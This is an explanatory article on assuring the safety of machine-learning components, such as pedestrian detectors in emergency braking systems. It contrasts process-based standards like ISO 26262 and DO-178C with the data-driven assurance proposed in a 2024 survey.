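# Data-driven safety assurance for machine-learning systems compared with process-based safety engineering

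## How safety standards assure conventional software

Safety assurance means producing justified confidence that a system's remaining risk is acceptable. Engineers have assured the software in cars, aircraft, trains and industrial plant mainly by controlling how they develop it, an approach called process-based assurance. They write down what the software must do, trace each requirement into the code, verify the result with techniques that a safety standard prescribes, and keep the records. This approach does not fit learned components well, because their behaviour comes from training on data and not from written program logic. The usual example is a neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images. Some researchers argue that such components need data-driven assurance, in which confidence rests mainly on datasets, measured performance and monitoring, before and after release.

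The general standard for process-based assurance is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. It sets out a safety lifecycle for electrical, electronic and programmable systems in any industry. The series' volume of definitions, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), names the development of sector standards as a major objective. ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 for road vehicles. Aviation has a separate line of documents, and DO-178C is the current one for airborne software. All three standards grade each function by the harm its failure could do and require more rigorous development for higher grades. The grade is a safety integrity level (SIL 1 to 4) in IEC 61508, an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL A to D) in ISO 26262, and a software level (E up to A) in DO-178C.

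### Emergency braking under ISO 26262

An automatic emergency braking system measures the distance to whatever is in front of the car, calculates whether a collision is coming, warns the driver and, if the driver does not react, applies the brakes. A team developing one under ISO 26262 begins with the concept phase, well before any software exists. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018) covers this phase, in which the team defines the system, carries out a hazard analysis and risk assessment, and then sets safety goals and a first set of safety requirements.

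In the hazard analysis, the team lists the ways the function could malfunction and the driving situations in which that would matter. It then rates each combination on severity (how badly people would be hurt, S0 to S3), exposure (how common the situation is, up to E4) and controllability (how hard it would be for the driver to avert the harm, up to C3). A lookup table in the standard turns the three ratings into an ASIL. The worst rating on all three gives ASIL D, and each point off any rating lowers the result by one grade, down to "QM", which means that ordinary quality management is enough.

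Sini and Violante (2020), in *A Simulation-Based Methodology for Aiding Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Hazard Analysis*, carried out this analysis for emergency braking. They took standard scenarios from European and American test programmes, switched the braking function off in a vehicle simulator without warning the driver, and had a simulated driver who never brakes. The speed difference at impact gave the severity, with 36 km/h or more counting as S3. The time to collision gave the controllability, with less than three seconds counting as C3 and four or more as C1. They set exposure to its maximum throughout, since all the situations are common. Four of their twelve results show the spread:

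| Scenario | Speed difference at impact | Time to collision | Ratings | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver breaks off an overtaking manoeuvre behind another car | 3.6 km/h | 10.9 s | S0, C1, E4 | QM |
| Car 12 m ahead brakes gently (2 m/s²) | 22 km/h | 3.8 s | S1, C2, E4 | ASIL A |
| Stationary car ahead, approached at 50 km/h | 42 km/h | 8.9 s | S3, C1, E4 | ASIL B |
| Car 12 m ahead brakes hard (6 m/s²) | 41 km/h | 1.0 s | S3, C3, E4 | ASIL D |

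Sini and Violante assigned ASIL B to the safety goal that the system brakes when there are obstacles in front of the vehicle. They set aside the only ASIL D result as foreseeable misuse, because a driver who follows at 12 m has chosen to ignore the safe distance and a warning sound could discourage that. Another team might well have kept the D. Sini and Violante cite earlier work in which different groups of engineers graded the same safety goal differently and sometimes revised their own grades. So the level, which determines how rigorous all later work must be, is partly a matter of judgement. The level also applies only to that safety goal, not to the whole system. Sini and Violante left out the opposite malfunction, braking hard with nothing ahead, which would need its own safety goal and level.

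The work then follows the V-model, which pairs each level of specification with a level of testing. Part 6 of ISO's *Road vehicles*, which covers software, describes the lower half of the V. The team refines the safety goal into technical requirements, divides these between hardware and software, and derives software safety requirements that account for timing, interfaces and every operating mode of the vehicle. These requirements inherit the goal's ASIL. One might require the software to request full braking within a set number of milliseconds when the computed time to collision falls below a set threshold and the driver has not reacted. The team then designs the software architecture, followed by the design and code of the individual units. Moving back up the V, it tests each unit against its design, the integrated units against the architecture, and the finished software against the software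 safety requirements. An assessor can then trace any requirement to the code that implements it and the test that covers it.

The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines verification as establishing that a system meets its specification, and validation as establishing that the system is fit for its safety purpose. A braking system can pass every verification step and still fail validation if the specified threshold leaves too little room to stop.

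At each step ISO 26262 has tables of methods. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, counted 75 software techniques in Part 6, of which 34 apply to single units and the rest to the architecture. For each ASIL, "++" marks a method as highly recommended, "+" as recommended, and "o" means no recommendation for or against. These are four of the nine topics that coding guidelines must cover:

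| Topic | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement of low complexity | ++ | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| Use of style guides | + | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| Defensive implementation techniques | + | + | ++ | ++ |
| Concurrency aspects | + | + | + | + |

One example of defensive implementation is checking that a divisor is not zero before dividing by it. If Sini and Violante had kept the ASIL D, such checks would have been highly recommended for the braking software instead of recommended. A team may replace a method listed in the tables with another if it gives a rationale for why the substitute satisfies the same requirement. It may also depart from a requirement altogether if its rationale passes an evaluation. At the end, the team hands over a set of specifications, analyses and test reports, which the standard calls work products. The standard never requires the team to estimate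 how often the finished software will fail.

The 2018 edition is in force, but ISO is revising it. *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*, a draft for the next edition, went to a twelve-week ballot in October 2026.

### Random and systematic failures

For hardware, the same family of standards sets numerical targets. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Chapter 2. Concepts and Requirements* gives the IEC 61508 targets for random hardware failures. At SIL 4, the level usual for critical railway signalling functions, the target for a continuously operating function is between one failure in a hundred million hours and one in a billion hours. The standards treat software differently because they distinguish between two kinds of failure.

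A random failure comes from a process such as wear, corrosion or fatigue. Engineers can't predict when a particular relay will stick, but they can measure how often relays of that type stick and use the failure rates of the parts to calculate a failure rate for the system. They can also add a second relay in parallel as a backup. A systematic failure comes from a mistake in specification or design and recurs whenever the same conditions recur. The IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure* gives such a failure a probability of 1 once those conditions hold. Running a second copy of a faulty program doesn't help, because both copies fail under the same conditions.

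Software has only systematic failures, because it does not wear out and its faults are present from the first day. It also lacks the safety margins of other engineering. A designer who is unsure of a beam can make it thicker, because a beam that carries ten tonnes will also carry nine. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that software lacks this continuity and fails on specific, often obscure combinations of events rather than because some identifiable stress has grown too large.

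Software failures can be described with probabilities, as Butler and Finelli showed with a simple model in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). The program is fixed, but its inputs arrive in an unpredictable order and some of them trigger a fault, so from outside the failures appear random and have a rate. That rate depends on the operational profile, which is the probability of each kind of input in real use, so the same program can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another. Engineers could therefore set a failure-rate target for braking software just as for a brake valve, but it is difficult to show that the software meets it.

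### Why testing could not carry the argument

The debate arose from a civil aviation requirement for fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini note that the rule did not count software faults. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over a 30-year life, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

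To support a claim of less than one failure per billion hours at 95% confidence, testers need about three billion hours of operation without a failure. A thousand copies running day and night would take about 340 years to accumulate those hours.

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA's Langley Research Center, started from a still stricter target, a failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour mission. Software that just meets this target fails on average once in ten billion hours, so the expected time to see one failure is 1.14 million years when testing a single copy and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies. Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion with a Bayesian argument, in which an observer updates a prior belief on the evidence. If software has run for some period without failing, and the observer has no other reason to trust it, it has an even chance of running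 that long again without failing. The observer must therefore see a billion failure-free hours to have even odds of a billion more. An observer can do better only by starting with a strong belief in the software, which must be justified separately.

The method fails even if testers fix faults as they find them. They first find the faults that cause failures most often, so later faults take longer to find, and removing them improves reliability less. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures from the testing of a command and control system, total test time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, from 6,380 to 74,364 units, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054. Butler and Finelli extrapolated such a trend for one experimental program, in which removing successive bugs had reduced the failure probability per input from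 98% to 0.08%. If the trend held, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

These results depend on the size of the claim and on how often the system has to act. By Butler and Finelli's arithmetic, a system that receives one input a month would need only 16 days of testing for the same target if each input took a tenth of a second to test. Flight control software, at the other extreme, handles ten or more inputs every second. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the software part of IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for safety validation at SIL 4, although another part states that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way. The 1993 argument concerns extreme claims and leaves open that testing can establish a failure rate of one in a thousand or one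 in a hundred thousand. Learned components often have error rates in that range or worse.

Because the reliability of the most critical software can't be measured, the standards rely on the development process, which engineers can control and inspect. A careful process does prevent and remove systematic faults, but following one doesn't show how low the failure rate will be. Littlewood and Strigini examined how much confidence a method's past success can justify. Suppose a development method has produced ultra-reliable software on all of *n* past projects, and there is no other evidence about it. The probability that the next project also succeeds is then (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, that is 11/12, which leaves a chance of about 8% that the new product falls short. Few methods have even that record, since hardly anyone collects the data, and the calculation optimistically assumes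 that the new project resembles the old ones.

Littlewood and Strigini returned to the question in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), and their view had changed little. They repeated their earlier paraphrase of DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C: since nobody can prove the very low failure probability in practice, "some other, insufficient method of certification will be adopted". Some readers had called this a caricature. Others had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same mathematics, that certification without a probabilistic demonstration was right because no such demonstration was possible. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that prescribing good practice is a reasonable way to achieve good software. But they complained that practitioners had gathered little evidence of how well the practices work, and that users of IEC 61508 still had no agreement on what one may claim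 about a system because its developers followed the practices for a given SIL. They also suggested that evidence of a good process is better read as support for the belief that a program may contain no faults at all, which is a different claim from a bound on its failure rate.

Process-based assurance became the norm because no one could obtain direct evidence that software met the low failure rates aviation required. Its own link to a failure rate remains weak, so data-driven methods are not inferior to it merely because they are statistical.

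### Where learned components enter

In a modern emergency braking system, ordinary code compares the time to collision with a threshold, but a learned component often detects the pedestrian. Its developers divide their data into three parts. They fit the component to the training set, compare candidate versions and settings on the validation set, and hold back the test set until the end to estimate how often the finished component errs on new examples. (This "validation" is a step in model building, largely unrelated to what safety engineers call validation.) Some error almost always remains. An error counts as a safety-related failure when the wrong output could contribute to harm, as when the component misses a pedestrian. Drawing a box a few pixels too wide around a parked car usually would not count.

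All such estimates hold for stated conditions. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work, such as motorways in daylight and good weather. An out-of-distribution input is unlike the data used to train and test the component. Such inputs can occur inside the ODD as well as outside it, because no dataset contains everything a system may encounter on a motorway in daylight.

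A detector that misses a pedestrian in fog may be working as built, without a fault or bug. When a function works as built but its limits cause a hazard, those limits are called a performance insufficiency. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning behaviour and explicitly excludes nominal performance, so a companion standard, ISO 21448, covers this case under the "safety of the intended functionality". According to Sini and Violante, ISO 21448 classifies driving situations as known or unknown and as safe or unsafe, and aims to find as many of the unknown unsafe ones as possible, because engineers can reduce a risk only after they know of it. A crash in which a car does not brake for a person can therefore fall under either standard, depending on whether the system malfunctioned or worked as built but performed inadequately.

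Engineers combine the different kinds of evidence in an assurance case, also called a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, requires an assurance case in which evidence and reasoning support every safety claim. Both unit test reports from the V-model and an error rate measured on a test set can serve as evidence in such a case.

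## Which assumptions machine learning breaks

The methods in ISO 26262 and DO-178C depend on developers being able to specify what the software should do, trace each requirement to the code that implements it, read that code, and verify each part separately. They also depend on a verified part staying verified until somebody changes it. Hand-written programs usually meet these conditions well enough that nobody discusses them. A learned component weakens all of them, some more than others.

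### Specifying a pedestrian

In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) call a specification complete if it allows exactly one output for each legal input. A partial specification rules out some outputs and leaves others open. Both kinds pair a precondition with a postcondition. A function *F* satisfies the specification if, for every input *I* that meets the precondition, the pair (*I*, *F*(*I*)) meets the postcondition. This requirement makes a specification valuable for safety because it covers every input that meets the precondition, including those nobody has tested.

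In an emergency braking system, the rule that compares the time to collision with a threshold has a complete specification, but the pedestrian detector does not. Salay and Czarnecki show why by trying to write one. An object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and standing, is almost certainly a pedestrian, but this rule misses people who are in wheelchairs, have one arm, or have their heads hidden behind a sign. Nearly every pedestrian is less than eight feet tall, but so is a litter bin. The rules also use words such as "leg" and "head", which are no easier to define in terms of pixels than "pedestrian" is.

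This difficulty is also the reason for using machine learning here. Salay and Czarnecki would make teams show that they need it, and require ordinary programming wherever a complete specification exists. The requirement "Detect obstacles within 10 metres" can be completely specified, and lidar or radar with conventional signal processing can meet it, but "Detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" can't be. If the car only has to avoid people, the obstacle requirement is enough, since it includes them. The car has to identify which obstacle is the pedestrian only when it can't avoid hitting one of two obstacles.

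Developers can still write partial specifications. One useful kind is an invariant, a change to the input that should not change the output. For example, if *g* shifts an image one pixel to the right, then *F*(*g*(*I*)) should equal *F*(*I*) for every image *I*. The rest of the intended behaviour has to come from examples, and a dataset is a poor substitute for a specification because it covers only the inputs it contains.

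Conventional specifications have gaps too. Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, argues that formal specifications never capture everything their users care about, because much of what makes software fit for its purpose is tacit knowledge. But a gap such as a badly chosen braking threshold mainly affects validation, and an engineer can still verify the code against the threshold. The pedestrian detector has no complete specification to verify it against.

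Some learned components avoid the problem. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, describe a function from Collins Aerospace that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. A compact neural network replaces a slower conventional algorithm. The developers can presumably use that algorithm to find the right answer for any input, whereas perception tasks have no equivalent reference.

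### Tracing requirements into weights

Aviation's assurance processes require explicitly specified behaviour that engineers can trace down to the source code, according to *AFE 87* (Redman, Ward and Carrico, 2020), the report on a project that included Airbus, Boeing, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and NASA. Under DO-178C, engineers trace system requirements to high-level software requirements, then to low-level requirements detailed enough to code from, and finally to the code. A reviewer can also pick any line of code and check which requirement it serves, and a line that serves none is suspect.

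Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024), in *ML meets aerospace*, described how this chain changes for a learned component. The high-level requirements lead to requirements on the data and on measured performance, and the datasets replace the low-level requirements. An auditor can follow each of these steps, but can't trace requirements through training, which turns the data into weights, the numbers that determine how a network responds. Nobody can identify the weights that implement "detect people in wheelchairs", or say which requirement a given weight serves.

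The gap matters most when something goes wrong. If braking code fails a test, an engineer traces the failure to the faulty unit, corrects it and repeats the tests that cover it. But there is no faulty line to correct when the detector misses a person in a wheelchair. Salay and Czarnecki list possible repairs, including more data, different features, another type of model and a changed training procedure. Any of these can also change how the detector responds to images without wheelchairs.

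### Reading and covering the code

ISO 26262 recommends that people inspect designs and code, and they can't usefully inspect several million weights. Salay and Czarnecki estimated how much this costs. They gave each recommended method a weight of 1 and each highly recommended method a weight of 2, then calculated the weighted share that remains usable when the specification or the readability is missing. These are averages over the four ASILs:

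| Situation | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
| Readable implementation, no specification | 50% | 52% |
| Specification available, unreadable implementation | 26% | 97% |

Losing readability rules out three quarters of the verification methods but hardly affects testing, because most tests need only inputs and expected outputs. A neural network that detects pedestrians has both problems.

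Structural coverage, one of the affected methods, measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. ISO 26262 lists three versions. Statement coverage is the share of statements that the tests execute, and branch coverage is the share of branches they take. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) also requires the tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. Engineers use structural coverage to find missing tests and unintended functions, because code that has never executed after the tests for every requirement have run indicates one or the other.

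A very small network shows why this fails. Suppose it receives the distance *d* to an obstacle, in metres, and should call for braking whenever *d* is below 20. It has four neurons. Each does a simple calculation and replaces a negative result with zero, an operation called ReLU (rectified linear unit):

- *h*₁ = max(0, 20 − *d*)
- *h*₂ = max(0, *d* − 4)
- *h*₃ = max(0, *d* − 5)
- *h*₄ = max(0, *d* − 6)

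The output is *y* = *h*₁ − 20*h*₂ + 40*h*₃ − 20*h*₄, and the car brakes if *y* is greater than zero.

A tester tries two distances. At 2 m, *h*₁ is 18 and the other neurons give zero, so *y* = 18 and the car brakes. At 30 m, the neurons give 0, 26, 25 and 24, so *y* = −520 + 1,000 − 480 = 0 and the car does not brake. Both answers are right. The two tests execute every line and take both branches of every "max" and of the final comparison. Each decision has only one condition, so they also reach 100% MC/DC.

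At 5 m, however, *h*₁ is 15, *h*₂ is 1 and the others are zero, so *y* = −5 and the car does not brake. It does not brake for any obstacle between about 4.76 and 5.26 m away.

A programmer who wanted that gap would have to write a branch for it, and a coverage tool would report that no test had entered the branch. In the network, the gap comes from the three numbers −20, 40 and −20. Setting them to zero makes the network correct at every distance but doesn't change the code, the coverage or the output of either test. Counting which neurons are active together doesn't help much either. The neurons switch on or off at 4, 5, 6 and 20 m, which makes five combinations. Tests at 2, 4.5, 5.5, 10 and 30 m cover all five, and they all pass. A network with *n* such neurons can have up to 2ⁿ combinations, so even this much testing is infeasible for a real detector.

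Bezzecchi and colleagues note that a single test case can achieve 100% structural coverage of a neural network, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree.

Researchers have looked for better measures since 2017, when a tool called DeepXplore introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons that tests push above a threshold. With a threshold of zero, the two tests at 2 m and 30 m already give the braking network a full score. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, examined a leading successor that scores how widely the neurons' outputs vary. Two tests that drive a neuron to +10 and −10 give a variance of 100. Adding two more at +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, although the larger set includes both original tests. The designers addressed this by counting only tests that raise the score, but that makes the result depend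 on the order of the tests. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, changing the order lowered the score by up to 10.42%. The score also has no maximum, so testers can't use it to decide when to stop. Threshold-based measures avoid these faults, but Luettig and colleagues report that studies have found neurons to be a poor substitute for lines of code.

### Deterministic and still wrong

Most neural networks in cars and aircraft always produce the same output for the same input. Training usually involves chance, but afterwards the weights stay fixed and running the network is arithmetic. The braking network above gives −5 for an obstacle at 5 m every time. People often explain the trouble by saying that neural networks are random, but that is wrong for most of these networks. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) makes the same mistake when it argues that a neural network trained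 on data does not satisfy what it describes as DO-178C's assumption that the same input always produces the same output.

*Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) states that a model is a function from inputs to outputs if its code is deterministic and it does not learn in operation. A panel of NASA and industry specialists listed "All AI is non-deterministic" as a myth, according to Aerospace America's *Myths busted AI systems are not inherently unsafe concludes aviation experts*. The glossary of The Air Current, an aviation trade publication, adds that a frozen model also needs suitable hardware to be deterministic. Luettig and colleagues mention processor features that can disturb determinism. Many language models are exceptions because they choose their words by random sampling, and a component that keeps learning in operation will change its answers.

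*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* quotes CoDANN II, a report on neural networks for Europe's aviation regulator, as saying that "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic". This describes how training fits a network to its requirements, but it may have caused confusion by seeming to suggest that the finished network gives different outputs for the same input.

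A detector's misses are therefore systematic failures. They are hard to deal with because no one can write down the correct behaviour in full or find the error in the code. Salay and Czarnecki point out that such failures fit awkwardly into ISO 26262, which tolerates a low failure rate in hardware but treats every failed software test as serious, because engineers can eliminate an error on a known input. A learned component fails systematically, as software does, but typically still fails some of its tests when development ends.

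Aviation's standards committee also has not fully resolved whether a learned component must be correct or may make some errors. One slide in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides on a draft standard for learned components, describes a deployed model as software that is either correct or incorrect. The same slide equates safety in machine learning with performance at thresholds and the acceptance of some error.

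### Verifying parts separately

The V-model depends on dividing a system into units that engineers can test one at a time. If a car has a separate pedestrian detector, engineers can still test the detector on labelled images and the braking rule against its requirements. An end-to-end system has no separate lane detection or path planning to test, because one network turns raw sensor data into steering commands.

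Salay and colleagues advised in 2017 that ISO 26262 should allow machine learning only in individual units, with a programmed architecture connecting them. An end-to-end network may develop parts with distinct functions during training, but retraining on slightly different data can rearrange them arbitrarily. End-to-end learning can also need an exponentially larger training set than a programmed architecture does. Keeping learning inside units still leaves a problem, because ISO 26262 limits the size of units so that people can understand them, and it is hard to judge the complexity of a network that nobody can read.

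Part of the industry has gone against the 2017 advice and moved toward end-to-end systems. Luettig and colleagues describe version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, which US drivers were testing in 2024, as a significant step toward end-to-end driving. Saeeda and Abraham (2026) report in *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development* that people in the automotive industry repeatedly described a shift to end-to-end architectures based on transformers, the type of network behind language models. The remark they quote in support refers only to "evolving architectures", so it is weak evidence of how far the shift has gone. End-to-end systems need an assurance argument that does not start from separately verified units.

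### Staying verified

Verification of a conventional unit normally holds until someone changes the code, and engineers can then work out which tests to repeat. The effects of retraining are harder to confine. Salay and colleagues explain that training searches for a good set of weights and can settle on any of several, so it may produce a different network even from the same data. Two networks that behave alike may also have very different structures. An assessor therefore can't easily apply findings about the old network to the new one.

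A component can also get worse without being changed. Luettig and colleagues describe data drift, in which the inputs gradually diverge from the training data. They compare it to hardware failure because it develops over time even if the developers made no mistake. Conventional software has a milder version of this problem, since its reliability also depends on the operational profile. But a programmer can often state the range of inputs for which the code is correct, which is much harder to do for camera images.

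Saeeda and Abraham's interviews show these problems in daily work. Between March and June 2025 they interviewed 13 practitioners and 3 researchers, mainly in the Swedish automotive industry, about requirements for perception systems. The interviewees said that models change faster than their documentation. For instance, a team adds the ability to predict where a cyclist will go, but nobody writes down how accurate the prediction must be or how far ahead it must reach. The written requirements then no longer match what the system does, which Saeeda and Abraham call semantic drift. Frequent retraining also leaves a backlog of unverified behaviour. New sensors add to the work, because a change in a lidar's precision can affect requirements at several levels, and engineers have trouble tracing those effects through a learned model.

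The interviews suggest that companies struggle to maintain even the traceability links that are still possible, such as the link from requirements to data. But sixteen interviews can't show how common these problems are or whether they have caused accidents, and hurried teams let documents go out of date in conventional projects too.

### How much of the standards still applies

The best-known attempt to measure the mismatch is Salay and colleagues' 2017 study, which is now partly historical because it examined the 2011 edition of ISO 26262. They went through all ten parts of the standard, looking for places where a learned component needs different treatment from other software, and found five:

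- **Hazards.** The standard's definition leaves out a driver who stops paying attention because the automation seems cleverer than it is, since nothing has malfunctioned.
- **Faults.** A learned component can have new kinds of fault, for example in its training set or learning algorithm. The resulting failure is the familiar one, a wrong output for some input.
- **Training sets.** Developers use them in place of the complete specification that the V-model presupposes.
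- **Level of use.** End-to-end learning removes the architecture of separate units.
- **Techniques.** Many of the prescribed methods assume hand-written code.

For the last of these, they assessed the 34 software techniques that apply to single units, assuming that learning stays inside the units. They found that some apply directly, such as testing at boundary values, which doesn't depend on how the component works inside. Others need adapting, such as the walk-through, in which reviewers go through the code step by step. The rest, about 40% of the techniques (roughly 14), have no meaning for a learned component. For example, one rule forbids using one variable name for several purposes, but a network has no variable names of that kind.

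That figure can mislead because some of the techniques fail only by assuming languages such as C, which would also rule out mature alternatives such as functional programming. A technique can also still apply but no longer be useful, as is the case with structural coverage. Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues (2019), in *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262*, interpret the result favourably, as showing that about 70% of the highly recommended unit-level techniques are usable directly or after adaptation. But they object that the study did not examine how well those techniques catch the new kinds of fault. They also note that IEC 61508, the parent standard, recommends against using artificial intelligence at all.

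Aviation has its own gap analysis, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), which SAE International published as AIR6988 and the European standards body EUROCAE published as *ER-022*. It was written by a joint committee of more than 500 engineers and researchers, according to *EUROCAE WG114* (Gabreau, Pesquet-Popescu and Kaakai, 2021). In their 2025 slides, SAE International and EUROCAE reduce its findings to three gaps: engineering starts from data instead of from requirements and models, humans can't directly understand the resulting design, and no one can trace the details of that design to the function's purpose. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the committee concluded that traditional development assurance is not sufficient on its own. The committee started from different standards than the automotive researchers but reached much the same diagnosis.

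Much of a process-based standard can still apply to machine learning, even if the standard is not sufficient on its own. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) reports an attempt to meet DO-178C at level C, the middle of its five levels, with a neural network that recognises airport signs. The developers analysed 23 objectives from DO-178C and its companion document on software tools. They met 14 directly and covered another 4, which concern tests of the executable code, by testing the network model instead. For the remaining 5, they relied on architectural mitigation, which means designing the surrounding system to contain the network's errors. The 23 objectives exclude planning, configuration management, quality assurance and the source code itself, where machine learning makes little difference, so the share of DO-178C that carries over is larger than 14 in 23.

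## The case for data-driven assurance and the replies to it

The developers of the runway sign classifier tried to keep as much of DO-178C as they could. In *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) argue that assurance needs a new basis. They reason that because engineers now build systems from data instead of explicit equations, the methods for showing that these systems are safe must also be based on data. Their critics reply that much of the difficulty has little to do with machine learning, and that careful engineering remains necessary however a system is built.

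### What the survey covers

The four authors work on automatic control and measurement at the universities of Erlangen-Nuremberg and Ulm. Their survey appeared in November 2024 and covers research, standards and regulation for AI safety in automated vehicles. They chose the literature by expert judgement, based on their experience with safety-critical cars, and added targeted searches of publication databases. They did not follow a systematic protocol, with search terms and inclusion rules fixed in advance. The survey is therefore a good guide to what the field discusses, but it can't show how widely researchers hold a view.

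They compiled three tables of standards. One lists 32 general standards on AI and software, and another lists 40 for automated vehicles. Most of these were already in force, and some were drafts. The last table lists 102 standards then in preparation, about a quarter from the international committee on artificial intelligence and 17% from the committee on intelligent transport systems.

Ullrich and colleagues found that automotive standards gave data less explicit weight than general AI standards did. The entries they group under "data" fit this finding. The general table has seven, six on data quality for machine learning and one on synthetic data. The automotive table has three, which cover maps and data dictionaries, not training data. But both tables are selections, and the 102 drafts were not public, so they had to be judged mostly by their titles and by related publications. Only two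 of the automotive titles pointed to data.

A standard's title doesn't always show what it covers. The automotive table lists a draft called "Safety and artificial intelligence", which ISO published as ISO/PAS 8800 the same year. According to *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), the standard covers the quality and coverage of training and test data, as well as monitoring in operation. The gap between the two groups of standards has therefore narrowed since the survey.

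### The argument for working through data

The survey's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To assure a system, engineers state their assumptions and check that the system works correctly while these hold. In a conventional system, the assumptions are explicit in equations and requirements. In a learned one, they are implicit in the architecture and the training data, and the test data reflect assumptions about where the system may be used.
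2. Developers often take a large pre-trained network and fine-tune it, which means training it further for their own task. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so earlier validation no longer holds.
3. Nobody can expect a general, closed-form proof of safety for systems this complex, especially as their behaviour depends on data both in training and in operation.
4. Verification must therefore work through data, whatever other methods engineers use.

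The premise about assumptions describes a real difference. If a programmer writes a braking rule that assumes a dry road, a reviewer can find that assumption and ask about ice. If all the training images for a detector come from summer, the detector relies on an unwritten assumption about winter coats. But some assumptions stay explicit, such as the car's top speed and the height of the camera. Those that move into the data become harder to check. If a training set has no wheelchair users in snow, a reviewer can't tell from the data whether the developers thought the case impossible or forgot it. A test set from the same collection has the same gap, so comparing the two won't expose it. Finding the gap requires data from outside the collection, which is easier to look for with a written list of what the data should cover.

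Ullrich and colleagues are right that old test results do not automatically carry over after fine-tuning. In one of the studies they cite, fine-tuning weakened the safety of language models even when users had not intended it. But they go too far in calling all earlier validation obsolete. Developers can freeze the pre-trained weights and train only some added layers. The frozen part then computes exactly what it did before, although the complete detector still needs new tests. Conventional code also needs new tests after a change, though usually fewer. Fine-tuning is a reason to repeat the tests after each training run, but it doesn't determine how much of the overall confidence should come from tests.

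The premise about proofs concerns general proofs of safety. Narrower proofs are possible, and the survey's table includes a published standard on using formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. The survey attributes the obstacle to complexity, but a more basic obstacle is that even a perfect prover needs a statement to prove, and nobody has a complete specification of what counts as a pedestrian. The survey's point that a transformer's attention mechanism responds to the data it receives in operation is less convincing, because a hand-written braking rule also responds to its input, and a network with frozen weights is still a fixed function.

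Together, the premises support the conclusion that nobody can assure a learned component without evidence from data, which few people on either side dispute. The premises don't establish the stronger claim that confidence should rest mainly on data, because a written hazard analysis or a record of how the team collected its images might still justify much of that confidence. The survey moves from the first claim to the second without further argument, and its definition makes this easy to miss. Ullrich and colleagues define data-driven AI safety assurance as an approach that builds on the assumptions embedded in data, uses data to verify and validate them, and extends to data-based analysis of the whole system. An ordinary test on labelled images already meets this definition. They concede that the definition is broad and leave its refinement to future research.

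They also concede that nobody has a general method for turning data analysis into reliable statements about safety. For example, it is still unclear how much a biased dataset or a shift in the data affects safety, or whether several redundant networks are safer than one. At the end of 2024, data-driven assurance in the strong sense was a research programme that manufacturers could not adopt.

Ullrich and colleagues also see a practical advantage in the approach, because it does not depend on how a component works inside. An assessor could examine today's network and its successor in the same way, without studying either design, which would be valuable in a field where architectures change every few years. The drawback is that an assessor who knows nothing about how a component was made can learn about it only from its tests. The observer in Littlewood and Strigini's argument is in the same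 position, with no reason beyond the tests to trust the software.

### Exploration, observation and mitigation

The closest the survey comes to a method is a cycle of exploration, observation and mitigation, which AI developers already use to improve performance. Suppose a team has trained a pedestrian detector on images taken in clear weather. The team explores by running the detector in fog, and observes how many pedestrians it misses. If the detector does as well as before, the test has not contradicted the assumption that fog makes no difference, and nothing needs to change. If it does worse, the team can mitigate the problem by narrowing the operational design domain to exclude fog, or by changing the component, for instance by adding foggy images to the training set, and then exploring again. The team should keep checking after release, for example with out-of-distribution detection,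 because an assumption that held at release may later fail.

A team can't test a poor detector on real pedestrians, so Ullrich and colleagues would run the first rounds of the cycle in simulation, where dangerous situations are easy to create and harm nobody. Simulated fog differs from real fog, however, so the team has to return to real roads step by step, with trained staff supervising. Ullrich and colleagues reject letting each car keep learning as it drives, because cars would then behave differently depending on where their owners had driven them. They would rather retrain centrally and release updates at regular intervals, which they compare to Germany's periodic vehicle inspections.

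The cycle is a form of testing and fixing, so it has the same diminishing returns that Littlewood and Strigini, and Butler and Finelli, found in conventional software. Ullrich and colleagues also do not specify how many conditions a team must explore before it can stop, or what failure rate it may claim after ten rounds without a surprise. Using one cycle for both development and assurance creates another problem. Once a team has used its foggy images to repair the detector, good results on those images are weak evidence that the detector works in fog generally.

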